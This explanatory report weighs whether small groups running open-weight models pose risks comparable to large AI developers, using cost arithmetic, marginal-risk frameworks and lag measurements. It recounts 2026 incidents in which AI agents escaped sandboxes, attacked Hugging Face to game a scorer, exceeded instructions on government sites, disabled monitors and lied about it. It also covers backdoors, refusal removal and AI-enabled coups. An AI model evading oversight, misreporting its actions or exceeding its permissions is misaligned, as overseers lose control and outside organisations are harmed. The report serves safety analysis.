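# Do Small Groups Using Efficient Open Models Pose Risks Comparable to Large AI Developers?

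## What is being compared, and what would count as "comparable"?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, have been published. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France have published such models, and the smaller ones run on a good home computer. The laws that California and New York have passed on catastrophic AI risk are aimed at the few companies that train the most capable models. People disagree about whether an individual or a small group with a downloaded model could do damage on the same scale as those companies. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "small group", "open model" and "comparable" in different senses.

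### Training a model and running it

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, by turning text into numbers and combining them with numbers stored in the model. These stored numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. To train the model, a computer runs it over a very large body of text, measures the error in each prediction, slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

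Running a finished model, or inference, leaves its parameters fixed and takes far less computation than training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that training Meta's Llama 2 series took 3.3 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips with 80 GB of memory, equivalent to about 376 years on a single chip. At the February 2024 rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, that comes to about $6 million. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of this kind of spending for free.

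People without a data centre can fine-tune or quantise an existing model, which is cheaper than training a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of data, for example to teach it a minority language or the style of medical notes. It can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Parameters usually take up 16 bits each, and rounding them to 4 bits cuts the memory they need to a quarter, with some loss of accuracy. Distillation trains a separate model on the outputs of a stronger one, rather than compressing the stronger model itself.

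### Closed and open weights

The parameters of a closed model stay with its developer. Customers send requests to a service that runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for abuse, fix faults and ban accounts. Between fully closed and fully open models, Bengio and colleagues distinguish models that people reach only through an app, models that accept requests from outside programs, and models (GPT-5 is their example) that customers can fine-tune on the developer's own system. Downloadable models are more open than these, but most are still not "open source" in the programmer's sense, because the developer withholds the training data and training code.

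Kapoor and colleagues list five things that change once a developer releases a model's weights. More people have access to the model, they can customise it more deeply, and they can run it on their own machines. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it. These changes help a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its premises, but they also help a fraudster whose account the developer would otherwise close.

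Publishing a model's weights weakens safeguards, the measures that hinder misuse, most of all. A closed service can combine refusals trained into the model with filters and monitoring around it. Once the weights are published, only the safeguards trained into them remain, and these are easy to remove. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples undid techniques meant to make models resist tampering.

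Microsoft and Nvidia argue in joint guidance, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. Openness changes who has to supply the controls, but it is not a measure of danger. A weak model is still weak when its weights are public, and the filters on a closed service can fail.

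### Three classes of model

"Open model" also covers too wide a range of sizes to be much use on its own. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, looked at the ten text models that people downloaded most from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that some had about 400 times as many parameters as others. For a small group the practical limit is memory, and the sum is short:

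memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 16 GB of memory. It fits on a gaming graphics card with 32 GB, with room left for the working memory that grows with the length of the text. At 16 bits, the same model would need 64 GB and would not fit. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters needs about 525 GB even at 4 bits, so it takes seven 80 GB data-centre chips to hold it, not counting working memory.

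| Class | Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | Usually undisclosed | Usually undisclosed | On machines the developer controls |
| Server-class open model | Hundreds of billions or more | About 525 GB for 1.05 trillion | Several data-centre chips, owned or rented |
| Consumer-hardware model | About 40 billion or fewer | 16 GB for 32 billion, 20 GB for 40 billion | One gaming graphics card or a good laptop |

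The lag is the time between when a capability first appears in the best closed model and when it appears in a given class of open models. Bengio and colleagues put it at under a year, but that figure is for the strongest open models, not those that fit on a gaming graphics card.

It is debatable how far server-class models are out of a small group's reach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Rental prices suggest otherwise, at least for running the models. Seven chips at the February 2024 price cost $12.60 an hour, or about $300 a day, so $10,000 would pay for a month. The framework's argument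 is stronger for fine-tuning, which needs more memory than running a model, and for expertise, which a group cannot rent by the hour. A group can also pay a hosting company to run the model, but then the host knows which model it is running and may be able to watch for abuse.

### Four kinds of actor

A large developer is a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on compute to train models at or near the state of the art. Some large developers keep their weights private, some publish them, and some do both. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-5 closed but released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Smaller developers can publish weights too, but most publishers of the strongest open models are large.

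Small groups are individuals, academic teams, hobbyist circles and criminal cells that spend between nothing and some tens of thousands of dollars on compute. They include malicious users and well-meaning researchers, who work with the same files and often the same techniques. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which then leaked a project's credentials when it met a trigger. The company did this to warn people, but someone else could use the same method to steal from them. Well-meaning groups can also cause harm by accident. Özcan and colleagues point out that seemingly harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and that standard tests often miss the change.

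Small groups also differ in skill. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers: ordinary users, who rely on published tricks and tools; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. They argue that what passes between tiers matters more than any one tier. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result, and an ordinary user then only has to download it.

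Suppose one person uses such a stripped model to shut down a hospital's computers. A company trained and published the model, and someone else removed its refusals. If we attribute all the harm to the attacker, small groups will look as formidable as large developers, even though no small group could have afforded to train the model. If we attribute it to "open AI" in general, we also blame hobbyists and university laboratories that had nothing to do with it, and a rule against small-scale training would not have applied to anyone involved. Arresting the attacker would leave the model available to everyone else. Withholding the weights would have prevented that, but it would have made little difference if an equally good model was already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues note that it remains unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

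### What counts as catastrophe

State laws give a usable order of magnitude for catastrophic harm, although their thresholds are conventions. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York first set its threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and has since amended the act.

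The rest of California's definition is a worse fit for small groups. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a smaller model falls outside it however many people it helps to kill. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
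- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

A criminal who steers a model step by step through a billion-dollar cyberattack does not obviously meet any of these. The legislature seems to have seen this gap, since it wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. For comparing actors, it makes sense to keep the harm threshold and drop the conditions about who trained which model.

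The words "single incident" also exclude societal harm, which is damage that builds up over many small acts. A million frauds of $1,000 each also cost $1 billion, but none of them is a catastrophe. Societal harm isn't always financial. Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot that people used to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, with techniques that predate the current open image models.

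### One against one, or all against all

"Comparable" can mean that one small group could do as much harm as one large developer, or that all small groups together could do as much as all large developers together. There are far more small groups than large developers. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, which gives a rough idea of the number of large developers. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and each model may have any number of users.

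The answer can easily differ depending on whether we consider one small group or all of them together. One fraudster with a laptop poses less risk than a company with a hundred million customers, but all fraudsters together might do more damage than any company's mistakes. It does not follow that they could also cause a pandemic, because adding more people who lack a necessary skill does not supply it. Whether small risks add up depends on the kind of harm and on whether those who attempt it have any real chance of succeeding.

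The comparison should also count the risks from large developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns about misuse of open weights that nobody can monitor, but it also notes that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

### Marginal risk

All this still leaves open how much of a harm to put down to the model. People committed fraud, broke into computers and looked up pathogens before there were language models. Kapoor and colleagues proposed the framework that most later work uses, which borrows from threat modelling in computer security. They ask for marginal risk, which one can write as a subtraction:

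marginal risk of a release = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Uplift is the same subtraction for one person. It is the person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model, minus their chance with the tools they would otherwise have had.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps, which they illustrate with altered sexual images of real people. The first is to identify the threat and the people behind it, here mostly individuals and online groups. The second is to establish the existing risk (Photoshop and face-swapping programs were already in use), and the third is to establish the existing defences, such as takedowns by social media platforms. The fourth is to gather evidence of added risk. Open image models can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, after which someone with no skill can use them, whereas the developer of a closed model can at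 least enforce restrictions. The fifth is to assess how easily defences could adapt, which is difficult in this case because many of the models run on a phone. The sixth is to state the assumptions, among them that models already released will stay in use. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk is considerable.

They judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They made that judgment in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so it should be checked before it is applied to later models. They also compared seven published studies of misuse with the six steps and found six of them incomplete. None of those six could show on its own that open models had added to the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong.

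The result of the subtraction depends heavily on the baseline. Publishing a model that explains a laboratory technique may add a good deal of risk compared with a web search, but it adds little if a closed model already explains the technique just as readily. The baseline also shifts, because each release becomes part of it before the next is judged. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of individually acceptable increases in risk can compound into a large one. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the framework also does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot handle dangers nobody has thought of.

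It also covers only intentional misuse. It excludes loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. Kapoor and colleagues set takeover scenarios aside as speculative. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them private. Their finding compares open and closed release, so it does not establish whether a small group could build or run a system capable of escaping control.

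## What risks do large developers pose that a small group cannot?

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI systems for more than a week. The systems broke into parts of the company's research network and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own systems only after Hugging Face announced it. Whether a small group could have caused the same trouble depends on how much OpenAI's size contributed to it.

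To compare large developers with small groups, we can keep California's threshold for catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion lost) and ask whether falling computing prices would eventually put each route to that harm within a small group's budget. A route that takes a fixed amount of computing needs scale only for now, because a small group should be able to afford that amount sooner or later. Other routes inherently need scale because they depend on having more than everyone else, such as the best model or the most users. Falling prices don't help a small group with these, because large developers pay the lower prices too.

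None of the 2026 incidents described below came near the threshold. They are useful mainly as evidence of how something worse could begin.

### Reaching dangerous capabilities first

The first company to build a model with a dangerous ability also has to discover that it is there. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

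A model can reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This evidence comes from OpenAI itself, though the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate a rating that delayed the release.

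OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" in hacking ability, one level lower, in February. Seven months between levels leaves outsiders little time to prepare. But a developer that reaches a level first with a closed model can decide who uses the ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the general release of Astra on September 3 with stronger protections against harmful hacking, and the company gave the advanced security functions to a small group of testers before extending them to other defenders.

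Building models capable of the July break-in currently takes scale, but OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match them soon. Unlike a small group running last year's model, whoever trains the best model will still meet each new danger before anyone has built defences against it.

### Running thousands of agents

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, issuing commands and reading the results. In July, OpenAI was using agents to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran each one in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, and meant to keep the agents from communicating. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them from July 8, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

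Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for others. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and passwords.

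Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason for joining the attack, based on the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents could already get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

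Having many agents helped in two ways. One agent found the Hugging Face passwords and later designed a way in, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. The agents could also run experiments that would have been too risky for a lone agent, because some could fail their own task while getting information for the rest. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones they could not have reached separately. Its evidence is limited, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact the report. They also relied heavily on AI tools, which often made mistakes, to read the logs. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, several times what a small group would spend in total.

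A small group could pay to run 1,200 agents for a day or so, if the seven-chip server from the previous section can carry ten agents at once. That figure is a guess, and the real number depends on the model and the length of the tasks. The group would need 120 servers at $12.60 an hour each, which comes to about $1,500 an hour or $36,000 a day. Prices will fall, so a swarm of this size requires a large developer's resources only for now. But large developers are expanding too. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. At ten agents per server, that would cost about $900,000 a day.

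After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real computers without a swarm. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the connection open. The models attacked three organisations with basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a malicious program that Claude had published ran on 15 real machines. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

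Here scale matters through simple multiplication:

expected incidents = number of runs × chance of an incident in each run

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A hobbyist who did 1,000 runs of the same tests, with the same faulty connection, could expect about 0.04 incidents. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs repeated one scenario, but it shows how a failure too rare for a small group to see can occur regularly at a large developer. Small groups together may run as many agents as the developer does, in which case such failures would occur regularly among them too.

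In later cases, OpenAI agents searching federal websites over the summer went beyond their instructions, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything confidential. The evaluator Transluce separately claimed that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the education site, but this remained unconfirmed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results.

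### Was it just poor engineering?

Many people think these stories are mostly about careless companies. Two sceptics of AI doom, writing in Breakthrough Journal, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught. By their account, the company then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets, put them in a badly secured sandbox and left off the safeguards it uses in its products. The sceptics compare the tests to test flights, which push an aircraft until something fails.

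Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know this. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic considers its three cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

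OpenAI places more of the blame on its models. Some of its agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then carried on, while others refused to take part. A badly built sandbox explains how they got out, but not why agents in the same sandbox behaved differently. The oldest of the Anthropic models involved in the three cases also continued after recognising that its target was real. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

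The Breakthrough writers also claim that every prominent incident involved models in training, in settings built to test their limits, but this is no longer true. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two agents doing ordinary internal coding jobs in October. One switched off safety alerts, and the other, running on the already released GPT-6 Astra, removed its own monitor and then denied doing so to the programmer. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

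If careless engineering was enough to cause the break-in, a small group with an equally capable model and no security staff could make the same mistake. Whether such a group could build the system itself is a question for later. If the training was at fault, the risk starts with whoever trained the model, and anyone who runs the model also takes on that risk if the company publishes the weights.

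### Automating AI research

Large developers also use their models to build the next ones. This could bring on every other risk on the list sooner, and it happens inside the company, where outsiders cannot easily see it. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the July attack.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, meaning it does large pieces under close direction. It does not work without people in any area that Anthropic measured.

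These numbers deserve some caution because Anthropic used Claude to assess Claude's own work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages, had Claude investigate how staff and models had carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had asked Anthropic to improve its staff surveys on the subject, with larger samples and finer answer options. METR also pointed out that research could speed up substantially before anyone fully automates it.

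A share of the work is not a gain in speed, either. If a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If the 26% of work that Claude leads were measured in working time, and Claude did it instantly, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, well short of twice as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead, or smaller, because somebody has to check its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

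AI systems' ability to reproduce research is still improving quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024, and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. If checking also becomes automatic, work can move faster, but people understand less of what they are approving. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

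A small group can use agents to improve small models for little money, but producing the next leading model takes training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and an agent cannot save the group that expense by writing better code. Progress at the frontier has so far depended on these very large runs, so automating research there also requires large resources, though a cheaper way to train would change that.

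### Many users, and weights worth stealing

A popular model repeats its flaws wherever people use it. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes 2.6 million changes a week to public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, or 4.5% of all such changes. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of these changes contained the same security hole, that would be 260 new holes a week, and an attacker who understood one would understand them all. A tool with few users cannot spread a flaw this widely.

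A company that publishes popular open weights can spread a flaw as widely as a company that serves a closed model, and the publisher cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded.

Closed weights can be stolen. A thief who copied Astra's weights would have a model of Critical hacking ability, and OpenAI could not cut off access by closing an account. Developers sometimes also keep "helpful-only" versions for testing, without the usual safety training, and stealing one would save the thief some of the work of removing that training. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of saved copies among OpenAI's protections for the model. The company had reason for concern, because by July 19 its own agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, although its account of the incident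 does not report that they took any weights.

Theft of model weights is a risk specific to large developers, because anyone can already download the models a small group runs. If a thief posts the weights of the best closed model online, every small group with enough hardware can run it without waiting for an open model to catch up.

### Concentrating power

The dangers described so far come from accidents, attackers or faults, but a large developer could also do great harm with systems that work exactly as their owners want. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do this work could remove that check. The paper describes three ways this might happen. The head of an organisation could replace its staff with AI systems loyal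 only to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then use, for instance in an army. Or a few people could keep the strongest models for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

*AI-Enabled Coups* uses "small group" in its subtitle to mean a few people at the head of a leading AI company or a government, not a criminal cell with a rented server. Hiding a behaviour in a model is cheap, as the ProjectDiscovery experiment showed. But the political danger of a hidden loyalty would depend on where the model is used, and governments are unlikely to run their armies on a hobbyist's model.

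Nobody has tried such a coup, so the risk remains hypothetical. It is also the clearest case of a risk that inherently requires scale, because it depends on exclusive control of the best systems. Publishing the weights would weaken that advantage, but it would also give malicious users the same abilities. People who fear a coup and people who fear misuse may therefore disagree about whether a company should publish its weights.

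### The power to stop

Large developers can also contain their models, which nobody can do with a published one. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model responsible, paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also records a temporary halt in training. OpenAI paused training again in September. The Insider, a Russian outlet relaying Reuters, reported in *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* that training resumed on October 1 without internet access, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for ways out and closed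 the ones they found. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its models.

These powers only help if someone uses them in time. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. When a research model got out of its training environment on September 20, the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw.

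Better training may help more than better containment. In a simulation based on the July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement on one test, but an Astra agent removed its monitor in October.

Competition also limits the pauses. Anthropic has argued that one company stopping alone mostly changes who is in the lead, and it has called for a way for developers in several countries to slow down together and check on each other. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI urged a slower pace in September, though they disagreed about how to do it, and that President Trump rejected new rules. For now, each company decides for itself when to pause and resume.

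## How far behind the frontier are the models a small group can run?

A large developer can keep a dangerous model closed or pause work on the next one. How much time this gains depends on how soon a small group can download an equally capable model. For open models that need server hardware, most estimates from 2026 put the lag behind the frontier at four to seven months. For models that run on one gaming graphics card, the lag is probably between six and fourteen months, but the evidence is older and thinner. People often apply the first figure to both kinds of model.

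### Server-class models on general tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model available, found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better, and counted the days between the two dates.

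The estimated lag depends on what "significantly better" means. The scores are uncertain because each rests on a limited set of results, so Epoch redrew those results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, even if it scored lower in the rest. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

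The gap in scores also suggests a lag of more than four months. It averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The best closed models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the index. At that rate, a four-month lag would leave a gap of only about 5 points, while an 8-point gap corresponds to about seven months.

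In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag over almost three years at three months and 7 points. The increase since then is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used different tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and got a result close to Epoch's stricter one. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026, and that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

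The largest of these models are also getting harder to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1,400 GB, which requires eighteen 80 GB chips. Renting the chips at the price used earlier would cost about $780 a day, so $10,000 would pay for just under two weeks.

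### Server-class models in hacking tests

The most detailed public measurement of how far open models lag in hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models it thought most likely to have been the best at hacking when they came out.

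One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually require at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" in hacking ability, and four months after that rating, anyone could download a model with similar scores on these tasks.

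In the other part, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack required 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

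AISI treats the long runs as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has only a few simulated networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. The networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good run does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

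Taking both parts together, AISI put the lag at four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had given six to ten months. The new figure covers only hacking, and AISI warned that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

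The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A group with $10,000 could pay for about 117 long runs with Opus, 217 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra runs help if a model sometimes succeeds by chance, but not if it always stalls at the same step.

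GLM-5.2 performed level with Opus 4.6 on CAISI's hacking tests, as it did on AISI's short tasks. In October, however, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject. By then the best open model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so Epoch's longer estimate does not show that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to treat AISI's narrower gap as a trend.

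### Models that run on one graphics card

None of these results applies to a model on a home computer. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. The main study of models on consumer hardware, which Epoch AI published in August 2025, found that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 (under $2,500), could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier.

Epoch set the limit for such a card at about 40 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. It then collected scores for the best models below the limit, drew a straight line through their progress over time, drew another through the progress of the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between the two lines in months. It did this for four measures:

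| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

The four measures overlap, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the two exams below it in the table. The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure based on people's judgments of the answers. But the small models were improving faster than the frontier there, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

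The limit of 40 billion parameters also assumes short texts of about 8,000 tokens. Models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens in a single answer, which more than doubles the working memory they need. On Epoch's figures, the card would then have room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters, although there are ways to save memory. An agent that works for hours also needs more memory, so the best model that fits on the card when answering short questions may not fit during a long task.

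Epoch lists no later edition of this study in its open-model research, but the data behind its May 2026 estimate are enough for a rough update. They include Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that would take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits. It came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1 (142.8, released in December 2024) and o3 (147.3, released in April 2025). It was therefore about ten to fourteen months behind. The best closed model at the time was about 12 points ahead.

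This is one model, and its score has a wide margin of error. The 90% interval runs from below o1's score to above that of GPT-5, which was only six months older than the model. Epoch also tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and a compressed copy on a home computer might do worse. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, would also fit on the card, but it is listed in the same data without a score.

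A much larger model from the same Alibaba family, with 397 billion parameters, scored only about one point higher than Qwen 3.5 Flash. Home users may lose very little by running the smaller model, or the benchmarks in the index may not test what large models do better.

### Why the real lag can be longer

Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to the benchmarks used to judge them, so these models' lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than its study suggests. It also notes that open models of all sizes tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-model developers put more effort into the public ones.

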